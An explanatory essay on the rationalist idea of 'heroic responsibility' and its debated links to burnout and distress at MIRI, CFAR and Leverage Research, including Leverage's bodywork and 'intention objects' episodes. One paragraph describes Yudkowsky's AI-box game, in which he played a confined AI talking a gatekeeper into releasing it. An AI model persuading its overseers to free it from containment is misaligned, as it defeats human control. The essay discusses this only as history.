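# Heroic responsibility, urgency and burnout in organizations that grew out of the rationalist community

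## What is heroic responsibility, and which organizations took it up?

Heroic responsibility means holding yourself responsible for the final outcome, whatever your role and whoever else is in charge. The phrase comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online fan fiction novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Many of its readers belonged to the rationalist community, which formed in the late 2000s around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. The community's members, many of them in Berkeley, California, wanted to reason better, and a good number came to believe that advanced AI might kill everyone.

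The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Leverage Research are nonprofits that grew up in or beside the rationalist community. In October 2021, two people who had worked in these circles published accounts of fear, strain and mental breakdown there, and some of their former colleagues disputed parts of those accounts. It is hard to judge whether heroic responsibility contributed to what they described without knowing what the idea demands of a person.

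### The conversation about bullies

The novel's Harry Potter is a child with a scientific education and a low opinion of adults. His friend Hermione Granger leads a band of eight girls who, in HPMOR's *Chapter 71*, patrol the school corridors looking for bullies to fight and victims to rescue. Four chapters later, she and Harry argue about what a responsible person does when other children get hurt. Hermione says she would have told Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and let her handle it.

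Harry answers that he means a different kind of responsibility, under which "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says that the school rules are no excuse, that somebody else being in charge is no excuse, and that even "trying your best isn't an excuse". If Hermione reports the bullies and her friend Hannah gets beaten up anyway, Hermione is still responsible. Her job ends only when she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls "permanently". *Heroic Responsibility*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, summarizes this as getting the job done no matter what, without shifting responsibility for it onto anyone else.

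In the speech, Harry doesn't rule out going to McGonagall, but he objects to the idea that doing so settles the matter. On this view, you can hand over a task but are still responsible for the outcome, so a sensible heroine might tell the teacher, watch what happens, and go higher if the bullying continues. Read this way, the idea is close to common sense about institutions that sometimes fail.

But Harry also says "fault", which suggests blame for what has already happened. By August 2012 readers were arguing about the passage on Reddit, in a thread whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, and HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* reproduce one of those replies. The commenter, PlacidPlatypus, held that whose fault it is doesn't really matter, and that responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". The notes' writer had grown up with much the same code and found it harder to live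 with, calling it one "that only gods can uphold". Holding to it while watching the nightly news "ended up damn near breaking me", the writer said, though other factors contributed. The speech therefore supports both resolve about what to do next and guilt about whatever went wrong, and we can't tell from the text which of these a given reader took away.

Heroic responsibility also does not specify a goal. A LessWrong user writing as Dumbledore's Army made this point in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) with the example of Osama bin Laden, who also decided that a job was his responsibility and carried it out.

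### Three essays from October 2008

Yudkowsky had worked out most of the attitude before he named it. In the first eight days of October 2008, he posted three essays on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays later moved to LessWrong. Each rejects an excuse that Harry later rejects when talking to Hermione. None of them contains the phrase "heroic responsibility", but LessWrong's editors list two of them as related posts on the page for that phrase.

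Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) criticizes the excuse of having done your best. Someone who sets out to flip a switch makes a plan that should end with the switch flipped, while someone who sets out to *try* to flip it can stop at a plan that might work. The second target is much easier, and almost any amount of effort will persuade people that they have hit it. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who wants to try to make a million dollars can do so by buying a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch. He grants that no plan is certain to succeed, but he objects to people aiming only to try. He asks readers to replace the question "What can I do?", since the honest answer tends to be whatever causes no inconvenience, with the question of what needs to be done, even if that turns out to cost three times their life savings. The essay closes with "Don't try your best. Win, or fail."

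Six days later, in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008), Yudkowsky criticized the excuse of having worked hard in the normal way. He starts from the Japanese term *isshoukenmei*, which he explains as a desperate effort, made as if your life were at stake. Desperation will help you lift a heavier weight than usual, but to lift a truck you need to do something nobody taught you and others may not understand. Yudkowsky ranks this "extraordinary" effort above the desperate one. He also calls it more dangerous, because a person who strains too hard tears a muscle, whereas a person whose clever idea goes wrong may blow up the truck and the bystanders. He recalls that when a friend of his younger brother wanted to change the rules of a game because ordinary rules were boring, he told the friend to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason.

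The last of the three, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), addresses the excuse that a problem can't be solved. Yudkowsky uses "impossible" to mean that no way of solving the problem is in sight, which a year or five of study may change. He asks the reader to stay aware of every reason to expect failure and still intend to solve the problem. He rejects talking yourself into confidence as another way to escape the tension between expecting failure and intending to succeed.

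His illustration is a game he called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to persuade another person, through typed messages, to release it. The other person had resolved beforehand not to, and would collect $10 for holding out. He won that game and a second one for $20, and he kept the conversations secret. After people began offering thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped there, writing that he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". He also wrote that the defeat "wrecked me for that day and the day afterward".

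The essay contains other cautions. Yudkowsky tells readers to reduce the strain if they can, says there is nothing heroic about making a more heroic effort than necessary, and wants the method kept for "very special occasions". But in the same essay he says that building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably acts for humanity's good, is impossible in this sense. Anyone who followed the essay's advice in a job working on Friendly AI would therefore have had reason to use the method every working day.

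The essays show what Yudkowsky urged his readers to do, and their LessWrong scores of about 120 to 230 points each show that people liked them. But the essays are weak evidence of how anyone at MIRI or CFAR behaved.

### Why the job seemed to fall to so few

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The argument that AI poses one goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote a passage that Yudkowsky later quoted at the opening of a paper on the subject. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design still better machines, and those could do the same. He concluded that the first such machine, which he called "the last invention that man need ever make", would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far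 behind.

If that is right, much depends on the goals built into the first such machine. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a mind that would act benevolently, given that an AI's psychology need not resemble a human's.

In 2008 hardly anybody worked on this for a living. DeepMind and OpenAI did not exist, and there was little beyond Yudkowsky's own organization and the Future of Humanity Institute, a small group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* describes the replies Yudkowsky kept getting. Some people told him the work was futile because corporations or armies would build the first AIs for their own ends. Others told him to get a master's degree and a doctorate first and publish on ordinary topics, a detour he thought would take at least ten years. He wondered whether they thought humanity could survive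 if everyone did everything the default way. His own plans assumed that not even a tenth of humanity would ever leave its comfort zone, so he pictured a small, privately funded project, a "brain in a box in a basement". The survival of the species would then depend on "whether we can put forth a few people" capable of something slightly out of the ordinary. He wanted those few to be very good, and looked for people with records like those of competitors in mathematics and programming olympiads.

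Many moral codes tell people to take responsibility for outcomes, and most people who accept one can assume that thousands of others are working on the same problem. But a LessWrong reader in 2010 who accepted Yudkowsky's view could more or less list the others by name, and if one of them took a year off, the world's total effort fell noticeably. The early community was roughly right about how few people were working on the problem, but that scarcity isn't evidence that any of them could solve it.

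### MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with the backing of Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI quickly. Within a few years he had become convinced that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to the mathematics and theory of making one safe. It had only a handful of employees for most of its first decade and perhaps two or three dozen by the late 2010s. Its money came from donors, including the investor Peter Thiel in the early years and later also Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), Yudkowsky expected most of his readers to know him either as MIRI's co-founder or as the man who wrote the Harry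 Potter story.

CFAR came out of the same office in 2012. Its founders included Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute, and Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster. It taught reasoning and self-improvement, mostly in residential workshops of four or five days for a few dozen people at a time, and had a staff of around a dozen at most. Fees covered part of the cost and donors covered the rest. While CFAR was still choosing its first employees, Yudkowsky appealed for money in an author's note to the novel, which HPMOR Podcast also reproduces. He told readers that "every dollar matters" and offered the hope of a world "where people aren't crazy all the damn time". He was thus inviting some people who had just read Harry's speech to Hermione to fund CFAR or come to a workshop. CFAR's workshops also drew some participants towards AI work, and it helped to run summer programs for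 possible MIRI researchers. In late 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would put reducing AI risk at the center of its mission.

Leverage Research is much more loosely tied to Yudkowsky's phrase than MIRI or CFAR. Geoff Anders, a philosopher by training, founded it in 2011 to improve the world through psychological research. He had his own theories and plan, which held that people who understood minds well enough could make others far more capable and then take on very large problems. Leverage was not mainly an AI organization, and early on it ruled out doing AI research. Private donors funded it, and at its largest, the group and the ventures that grew out of it had a few dozen people. Leverage was similarly ambitious to MIRI and CFAR, and shared their belief that a small group might achieve such large goals.

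MIRI, CFAR and Leverage drew on one pool of people. MIRI and CFAR shared office space in Berkeley for years, and staff and trainees moved between them. Leverage recruited among LessWrong readers and effective altruists, and organized early gatherings of their movement. People from all three organizations went to the same events and sometimes lived in the same houses, so someone who left a job at one of them did not necessarily leave the circle of friends.

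### From 2000 to the accounts of 2021

- 2000: Yudkowsky starts the Singularity Institute.
- 2008: He posts the three October essays.
- 2009: LessWrong opens as a forum of its own.
- 2010: The first chapters of the novel appear.
- 2011: Anders founds Leverage Research.
- 2012: CFAR begins work. Readers argue over heroic responsibility on Reddit.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute changes its name to MIRI. Leverage hosts a summit for effective altruists.
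- 2015: Yudkowsky posts the novel's last chapter on 14 March.
- 2016: CFAR announces its focus on AI risk.
- 2019: Anders winds up the first form of Leverage, known as "Leverage 1.0".
- 2021: In October Zoe Curzi, formerly of Leverage, publishes an account of her time there. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, follows within days with one about MIRI and CFAR.

Three terms for distress recur in those accounts and in the arguments about them. Scrupulosity is a persistent, distressing fear of having done or become something morally wrong, often with compulsive checking or rule-keeping. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. Cases of scrupulosity and burnout are hard to count, especially for outsiders, because there is no sharp line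 between them and ordinary conscientiousness or tiredness. Psychosis is rarer and usually easier to notice, which is partly why it came to dominate the public argument.

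## If the stakes are enormous, must one person take everything on?

Most people would accept most of the claims behind heroic responsibility, which helps to explain why it persuades. The argument has four steps:

1. The outcome matters enormously.
2. The institutions that ought to secure it often fail.
3. Handing a task to someone else doesn't guarantee that it gets done.
4. So I answer for the result, whatever my role and whoever else is in charge.

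Enormous stakes and unreliable institutions don't show that "I" must take everything on, because neither premise is about a particular person. People disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but hardly anyone doubts that extinction would matter. Schools, hospitals and governments do fail, and delegated work doesn't always get done. These facts give everyone a reason to want the problem solved, and perhaps to check that somebody is solving it.

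One missing premise is that the person can affect the outcome. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that we see ourselves as responsible within "a domain of secure competence", and that we can also take on responsibility for some things we neither intended nor controlled. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, agrees that responsibility can expand in this way and asks how far, whereas Harry's speech to Hermione sets no limit.

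The size of the stakes doesn't show that one person should take on the whole problem. Let V be the value of a good outcome, and suppose that taking charge of the whole problem would raise the chance of success by *a*, while doing one job within it well would raise the chance by *b*. The expected gains are *a*V and *b*V, so the better choice depends on whether *a* or *b* is larger, regardless of the size of V. For example, someone who is better at keeping an organization's accounts than at directing its research should keep the accounts, even if a great deal depends on the research.

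V doesn't cancel when the comparison is with something private, such as an evening off. If V is big enough, even a tiny increase in the chance of success outweighs that evening off and every one after it. By this reasoning, work that matters enormously becomes a personal duty without limit. One reply is that extra hours eventually stop helping, because tired people make mistakes. Another, which most moral traditions support, is that people don't always have to do whatever produces the most good.

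The argument also depends on nobody else working on the problem. In *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering in the rationalist community, the speaker accepts that sometimes nobody else will act, but asks listeners who are about to take on the world's problems, "how do you actually know that's true?" It was easy to check whether anyone else was acting on AI risk in 2008, but for most problems finding out takes some work.

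### On a hospital ward

On 29 October 2014, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who wrote as Swimmer963, posted an essay on LessWrong about what heroic responsibility would mean in a job like hers. It drew more than 200 comments.

She quoted Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, on his time as a junior doctor. In his account, he sees an odd test result and mentions it to a specialist, who recommends a scan without knowing how it works. A technician runs the scan with only a vague idea of why. The specialist uses the scan's number to make a diagnosis and sends Alexander to a second specialist for the name of a drug. A pharmacist works out the dose, a nurse who knows none of this gives the drug to the patient, and the patient improves. Alexander concluded that an intern is at best "a very well-functioning gear in a vast machine".

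A nurse who took Harry literally couldn't leave any of these steps to others. A wrong scan or a wrong dose would be her fault, so she would have to check the work of people who know more than she does, and her own work would go undone. Dixon-Luinenburg predicted that if average people in average conditions adopted the attitude, they would all get in one another's way and 99% of them would quit within a year.

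She had adopted the idea herself, and thought she would probably leave nursing. But she expected that if she told her colleagues about it, whom she called competent and motivated, they would either think she looked down on them or take it to heart and burn out. "So as a consequentialist, I'm not going to tell them", she wrote, meaning that she judged the choice by its results. Her figure of 99% was a guess, and no one in the thread had data. Still, she believed in the idea and knew the ward, and she expected the idea to do harm there, which counts against it as general advice.

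In the comments, Dixon-Luinenburg described a disagreement with a doctor over a gravely ill patient. The doctor wanted to delay an invasive treatment for as long as possible, but she thought this would only add days of suffering before the same treatment. A commenter suggested that the doctor might be weighing the long-term risks better. She had hoped for an option nobody had thought of but couldn't find one, and holding herself responsible for the outcome would not have produced one. She did have ordinary ways to intervene. Nurses suggest treatments to doctors and may refuse to give one they think unsafe, and pharmacists call about orders that look wrong. Hospital staff can therefore catch one another's errors without any one person being responsible for everything.

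Other commenters worried about accountability. If Alice makes a mistake, and Bob, Carol and Dan were all equally responsible for catching it, it's hard to say who should change what they do. One of these commenters proposed subsidiarity instead, the principle that whoever is best placed to deal with a problem should do so. People further from the problem give support, and take over only if that person can't do the job.

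Defenders of heroic responsibility replied that the critics had misread it, because a person who cares about results will rely on others wherever they are reliable. A nurse needs to eat in order to look after patients, but she shouldn't grow her own wheat in case the bakery lets her down. If it does, she gives up the right to say "you should have gotten it right" and can say only "I was wrong to trust you this much". Another defender went further and argued that if halting a hospital's routine would do more harm than good on average, heroic responsibility requires keeping quiet and watching other people make mistakes.

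This reply repairs the logic but makes the idea less distinctive. Heroic responsibility now means judging well whom to trust, which sensible people already try to do, and refusing to treat "not my job" as the end of the matter. A person who has just heard that everything is always their fault may also find it harder to trust anyone. One commenter, who wrote of having an anxiety disorder, objected that being told you are responsible for something doesn't tell you that you are allowed to delegate it.

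The answer depends largely on whether there is a working system to trust. A hospital mostly heals people, so doing one job in it well is worthwhile, though Dixon-Luinenburg allowed that a minister of health might improve things by taking heroic responsibility for a whole country's health care. In 2008 nothing comparable existed for AI risk, so the advice to play your part meant less. But even the smallest organization working on the problem had more than one job to fill. In another essay, *The Importance of Sidekicks*, which a reader quoted years later on LessWrong, Dixon-Luinenburg described how hard it was to want to support others and be told that she owed it to the world to become ambitious. There might be too few heroes, she wrote, but there "sure as hell aren't enough sidekicks". That reader said Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologized.

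### Employees who take ownership

The argument resumed on 4 November 2025, when John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, published a short explanation of heroic responsibility on LessWrong. He asks readers to imagine that they own a car dealership. A customer has bought a car with a faulty part, and the sales, legal, garage and finance departments keep passing the complaint around. Dealing with it is nobody's job, so it is the owner's, because the owner will lose the money. It is also the owner's problem if Bob, who handles the advertising, doesn't send out the ads, or if an outside advertising agency passes the owner's complaint from department to department. The owner may delegate any of this, but must make sure that somebody does it.

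Several commenters objected that this is just what owning a business involves. For them, the heroic case is the intern who notices the complaint being passed around and tells each department head that they need to decide who will handle it. One cited E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that ships were taking guns to the Congo and bringing rubber back. He worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint and set out to stop it. Morel is a good example for the defenders, though he didn't do it alone. He helped found the Congo Reform Association in 1904, which campaigned for years.

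The commenters then disagreed about whether employers want this from their staff. One thought the most valuable employees get a task done, whatever it takes, without needing more of the owner's attention. Another replied that plenty of owners dislike employees taking charge of things the owners want to control. According to this commenter, such owners may never notice that anyone rescued them, and they rarely share the money the rescue made. Some stop the work, because finding out who is supposed to do what can reveal things that powerful people would rather hide. A third commenter imagined a company adding "heroic responsibility" to its official values, and its employees concluding that the company wanted more work for less pay.

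Wentworth's example is persuasive because the owner in it can give Bob orders, replace the agency and keep the profits. An intern who takes on the same responsibility gets none of those powers.

Another commenter asked Wentworth whether every unsolved problem is then one person's responsibility, which would be absurd because the world has countless problems that nobody is going to solve. Two people gave much the same answer, that heroic responsibility covers every part of the problems you have taken on, and that you decide which problems those are. One of them wrote that it is "not a thing that's handed to you".

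That answer gets rid of the absurdity by adding the premise that I have chosen this problem. It fits the scene in the novel reasonably well, since Hermione had already set out to protect the other girls when Harry lectured her. But the obligation then comes from the choice, when it was supposed to come from the stakes. People are free to leave a problem alone only if its importance doesn't oblige them to take it on. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone they know may not feel that they have much of a choice.

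People don't always make the choice for themselves, either. One commenter found the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship with someone who kept telling him that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He got out by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible. Others replied that responsibility somebody else forces on you isn't heroic, and that it's fine to care about yourself. He pointed out that Harry's words don't allow for that, because another person's pressure would count as one more excuse.

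### A hundred people and one problem

A month before Wentworth's post, effective altruists had argued over whether their movement needed more of this attitude. On 4 October 2025 kuhanj, who organizes EA groups, posted *Taking ethics seriously, and enjoying the process*, a talk he had given to organizers of university groups. He quoted Harry's speech and said the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility. He thought the movement had become timid after FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, a major EA donor, had defrauded its customers. He said FTX's leaders had done "unbelievable damage" but had shown an ambition and urgency that the movement now lacked. He wanted the movement to regain both, with firm moral limits.

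Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that this was why he didn't want to encourage heroic responsibility, although he often took on the mindset himself. He thought its record was bad even leaving FTX aside. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, it is solved, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages only 0.01%, 99% of it remains.

Shah made up these figures to illustrate his argument, which depends entirely on the drop from 1% to 0.01%. If people who aimed at the whole problem still solved 2% of it each, they would do better than people who aimed at a share. Shah expected a drop for several reasons. People take on more than they can handle, or leave a useful job because they can't see how it will solve everything. They cut corners that turn out to matter, and undervalue management and maintenance. They also talk themselves into long shots, reasoning that even a 1% chance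 would be worth it when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. Shah granted that someone with good enough judgement would make none of these mistakes, but he didn't think people's judgement was that good, and preferred that they lean towards the normal way of doing things.

*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, another EA Forum post, more bluntly calls it "delusional and not helpful" to work on AI risk in the belief that you can fix it single-handedly. The writer still works on it, hoping to reduce the danger slightly.

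In reply to Shah, kuhanj said he had never heard of anyone turning down a job because it wouldn't solve everything. He thought people who take too little responsibility do far more harm than people who take too much, and that people notice that harm less because it comes from inaction. He also pointed to the examples of moral courage in his talk, including Harriet Tubman, who repeatedly returned to the American South to lead enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews by employing them in his factories. Another commenter cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, as someone who did enormous good without being reckless. A reply questioned the example because Petrov had acted fast, under uncertainty and against the views of the people around him.

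Admired heroes such as Schindler and Petrov did a great deal of good, but a list of them doesn't show how often heroic responsibility works, because it leaves out people who took matters into their own hands and made them worse. The heroes were also in a position to do something specific. Schindler owned the factories, and Petrov's job was to assess the missile warning.

The two ended up closer to agreement. Shah said his advice was for effective altruists, and agreed that it would be good if the wider world thought more like them. kuhanj said he didn't identify with the "everything is my fault" part of the speech, and accepted that people who already put doing good first in their careers risked going overboard. People who joined MIRI or CFAR because they were worried about AI presumably belonged to that group.

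### From responsibility to control

Ben Hoffman argued in *Against responsibility* (2017) that the attitude also harms people who never adopted it. He was writing about effective altruists he knew and the assumption that "you, personally" are responsible for everything that happens. He argued that taking responsibility for something means trying to control it, so people who take responsibility for everything will try to control everything.

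Hoffman wrote, "What you're willing to do to yourself, you'll be willing to do to others". He argues for this using the example of money. If a few thousand dollars can save a life, it is hard to justify spending anything on yourself, even the price of a cup of coffee. But other people waste money too. Suppose Alice gives hers to a society for curing rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives his to a charity that prevents malaria. An impartial observer would prefer Bob to have Alice's money. Bob has already given up any private claim to his own money, so he has no principled reason to respect Alice's claim to hers.

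From there, he argued, people start to treat others as obstacles. They hold back information that somebody might misuse, and tell simplified stories to get listeners to take the right action. They plan to gain control first and do good with it afterwards. But people with quite different goals would begin the same way, so they all end up fighting one another and never get to doing good. He saw this lead some effective altruists to make power plays and implicitly claim a right to deceive. Others froze, unable to weigh the consequences of every act for the whole universe, and got relief only when somebody with authority told them what to do and how much was enough, which gave the first group a following.

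Hoffman also objected that making each person responsible for everything counts the same responsibility many times over. Suppose two people must turn their keys together to open a safe. Each can truthfully say that it would have stayed shut without them, but if each claims all the credit, together they claim 200%. A commenter on Wentworth's LessWrong post brought up the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that avoids this double counting. It averages what each person adds across every order in which the people could have joined. Here it gives each person half the credit. The commenter thought it was a mistake to believe you deserve all the blame, but that acting as if the whole job were yours can still help when everyone is waiting for someone else.

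Hoffman's step from responsibility to control doesn't hold in every case. A parent who feels responsible for how a teenager turns out may do best by interfering less, and a manager who wants a project to succeed may do best by leaving a good engineer alone. If seizing control does as much damage as Hoffman believed, a person who cared about the outcome would avoid it. He was describing a tendency he had seen around him. He didn't count how many people behaved this way, and he said that many effective altruists were doing good work for good reasons. One reader replied that taking advice needn't be a sign of paralysis. This reader followed the recommendations of GiveWell, which researches charities, because its staff could spend far more time on the question.

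He is more convincing about people who are sure they are right. Boards, courts and rules about consent exist partly because confident people are often wrong, and somebody who must get the job done "no matter what" has a reason to bypass these checks. Some defenders on LessWrong answer that heroic responsibility never permits breaking basic moral rules and includes noticing when to give up. Harry mentions neither condition in his speech to Hermione, so readers who learned the idea there had to supply both themselves.

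## What happened to people at Leverage Research?

Leverage Research aimed to improve the world, and its staff spent much of the eight years of "Leverage 1.0" working on self-improvement. Some were happy there, but others came away badly hurt. The fullest account is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published on 1 July 2026 after two professional fact-checkers had reviewed it. Laurenson, a writer in the San Francisco Bay Area, interviewed the founder, Geoff Anders, and many of his former employees. One of her main sources, James Dama, is a close friend.

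### From improving the world to improving the staff

Anders told Laurenson that he planned his life in his teens. He would work out philosophy, then psychology, then how groups and societies function, and would then know how to intervene in the world and build teams to do it. In 2024 he showed her a chart of the plan, about ten boxes joined by lines. He had written "Answer all philosophical questions" in the first box and "Improve the world as much as possible" in the last. He had read about revolutionaries as a boy and noticed that most revolutions were bloody, so he decided to understand people before trying to change anything.

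Anders asked Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, for money, arguing that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because of a lack of insight into human behavior, and less because of a lack of money, ambition or technology. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave several hundred thousand dollars.

Anders had already drafted a theory of behavior, which he called Connection Theory, during his doctorate. It holds that people have basic goals and act to achieve them. If so, any habit a person dislikes follows from something they believe and should go away once that belief changes. To find the belief, Anders developed "charting", in which people draw boxes for their actions and beliefs and connect them with arrows. The rationalist community uses the word "debugging" for conversations of this kind, which are meant to find and change the beliefs behind unwanted behavior.

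Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, charted the discomfort he felt when he walked past strangers on the street. He and a colleague traced it to his beliefs about how society decides that some people are creepy, and discussed those beliefs until he felt them change. He recalled feeling waves of relaxation, and being much less anxious in public afterwards. Another researcher charted her beliefs about the cluster headaches she had suffered since childhood. More than eight years later, she told Laurenson that she no longer lost days to the pain.

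Neither of them had anything to compare the result with, but Anders argued that this might not matter. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in university psychology labs, to imagine taking a pill, floating off the ground for five minutes, and then doing the same with a second pill. Alterman wouldn't need a controlled trial to know what the pills did. The argument works for levitation because people never float on their own. But anxiety and headaches come and go, and people often feel better after talking for hours with an attentive friend. Researchers use controlled trials to separate these changes from the effect of a treatment. Without such trials, Leverage's staff had no good way to tell which of their methods worked.

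They were still thrilled with the results, and their ambitions grew. Freeman said they hoped to "crack the code" on what makes a few people extremely competent. They wondered how Elon Musk could run several ambitious companies at once while most founders struggled with a single dull one. They decided the answer was personality, and thought that if they could change personalities, they might produce people as capable as Musk but easier to get along with. In 2015 the group set up Paradigm Academy, a for-profit company that would look for a training formula and take a share of its trainees' future income. At a fundraising meeting for Paradigm in 2017, Anders promised Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline, within three years.

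Anders's chart showed understanding people as a step toward improving the world. After 2017, Leverage had a commitment to a funder to produce ten remarkable people by a deadline, and the people it could practice on were mostly its own employees.

### Living at work

From about 2014, Leverage occupied a four-story apartment building beside Lake Merritt in Oakland, which the staff called 454 after its street number. Perhaps half of them lived there, according to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous LessWrong post by someone with friends at Leverage. The post's writer said that employees had to undergo charting with a "trainer" ("manager + therapist") and to train others in turn. Few of the staff had any professional training in psychology. Staff also signed agreements that stopped them from publishing almost anything, and one who started a personal blog on unrelated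 topics got a stern reprimand. Laurenson found that some foreign employees depended on their Leverage jobs for their visas.

An employee could therefore depend on the same organization for a salary, a bedroom, most of their friendships, something like therapy and the right to stay in the country. Falling out with a manager might put all of these at risk.

Many people loved Leverage in its early years. Emily Crotteau, who had discovered the rationalist community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and joined Leverage in 2015, remembered that time as "very, very idyllic". The staff put on plays, sang sea shanties and mostly picked their own projects. They were also alert to the danger of becoming a cult, and watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" more than once.

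Accounts of the working hours differ. Anders showed Tallinn a spreadsheet in which he had logged more than 100 hours a week. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), someone who had visited for a couple of months in 2014 recalled that people "worked" (the visitor's quotation marks) about 80 hours a week, which supposedly demonstrated the power of their productivity coaching. But Laurenson's sources described enormous day-to-day freedom, and one compared the job to having tenure. These accounts are compatible, since someone who lives at the office and spends the evening charting a housemate's beliefs can count almost any waking hour as work.

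By 2016, recruiters were giving every candidate a warning from an internal handbook. It said that psychological self-improvement "can be quite painful" and that everyone who joined should expect serious emotional challenges. The recruiter then listed side effects the techniques seemed to cause: twitching, shaking, severe depression, paranoia, dreams and nightmares, and sexual arousal.

Leverage deserves some credit for telling recruits this. But candidates couldn't learn from a list of symptoms how common they were or how long they lasted, and people's circumstances changed after they heard the warning. Dama, a chemical physicist, heard it when he applied to join a new startup incubator at Leverage. He moved across the country in 2017, but the incubator soon fell apart, and he began working full time in the psychology program, which he expected to be temporary. When he heard screaming and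 hysterical crying through the walls of 454, colleagues assured him that this was a standard outcome.

### Bodywork and the meeting of July 2018

Charting had sometimes set off hours of shaking or crying, but most of the staff thought this was irrelevant. Around 2016 they began to notice areas of their minds that they couldn't seem to focus on. Some called the boundary around these areas "the partition", after the partitions that divide a hard drive, and wanted to get past it.

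Members of Leverage turned to bodywork, a kind of alternative medicine that involves touching or manipulating the body. An energy healer had impressed several of them in 2015. Two years later, the funder who had introduced her sent another practitioner, whom Laurenson calls David, and Leverage made him a visiting lecturer. According to Anders, David said he had learned from old masters in the East. A former member remembered him claiming that he could heal or cause cancer with a touch. One employee was extremely nauseous for days after a session with him. David didn't respond to Laurenson's requests for comment. An acquaintance of his told her that David's time at Leverage had traumatized him too.

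Crotteau turned out to have a gift for bodywork. But she increasingly had headaches or crippling anxiety after sessions. When a session left someone unable to work, her colleagues began to say it had "taken out" that person. They called it an "emergency" when someone screamed or convulsed and needed hours or days of help.

On 4 July 2018 she called a meeting about safety. She had listed the harms she knew of, including bad headaches, fever, nausea, fear and an inability to be around people. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes and unpleasant images that wouldn't go away. Crotteau was horrified and recommended slowing the research. The list came from people who gave and received the sessions, so it is good evidence that they were suffering. It doesn't show how many sessions passed without trouble, or whether bodywork caused every symptom.

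Soon afterwards Anders rebuked her. Crotteau said he suggested that she had done something bad by making the others less willing to experiment. Anders said he believed that she and her friends, a close group that included Dama, were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. In both accounts, a manager who had heard about injuries objected to the person who had collected the reports. Laurenson thinks the rebuke was about money, because bodywork impressed funders quickly and Anders had already used one of the three years he had promised Thiel.

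Crotteau considered leaving but stayed because she thought "it's probably gonna get really bad" and refused to abandon her colleagues. Several others told Laurenson that they had exhausted themselves and done things they believed were psychologically dangerous, because they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive.

### Intention objects

During bodywork, people sometimes saw vivid mental images, and occasionally two of them reported the same one. In one session Anders imagined a warehouse full of conveyor belts, and Crotteau and a colleague exclaimed that they had found a warehouse too. Members began to wonder whether they were perceiving things outside themselves, which they called "intention objects" and some called "demons". People who live together and talk about their inner lives all day might well come up with similar images on their own.

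Some of Freeman's colleagues believed they could sense information about a person from several feet away. He suggested testing this by putting the person behind a wall and asking the colleagues only whether anyone was there. They brought him examples they thought proved the point, but he could always imagine some other way they might have got the information. He still thinks they were investigating something real.

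In the second half of 2018 some members concluded that intention objects were contagious. They later called the following months "the Intention War". Tee Barnett, who had joined that year, said colleagues told him he was unintentionally passing objects to them, "sort of like a germ". They said they could sense this whether or not he could, so a denial from him could not have settled the question. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend, and he refused and left the subgroup.

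Dama tried to calm things down by bringing representatives of the subgroups together to share information. He and some colleagues thought of intention objects as similar to viruses, and came to think that each one affected people through a particular emotional weakness. They believed people could protect themselves by finding their weaknesses and working on them. This meant responding to frightening introspection with more introspection, which some members kept up for months or even years. Laurenson suggests that this mentality may have contributed to symptoms of post-traumatic stress, whatever the truth about intention objects.

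Leverage's own later explanation was that its research brought up some distressing psychological material, that people seemed to affect one another unintentionally, apparently through nonverbal communication, and that conflict escalated. It made too little progress on these problems and closed the psychology program.

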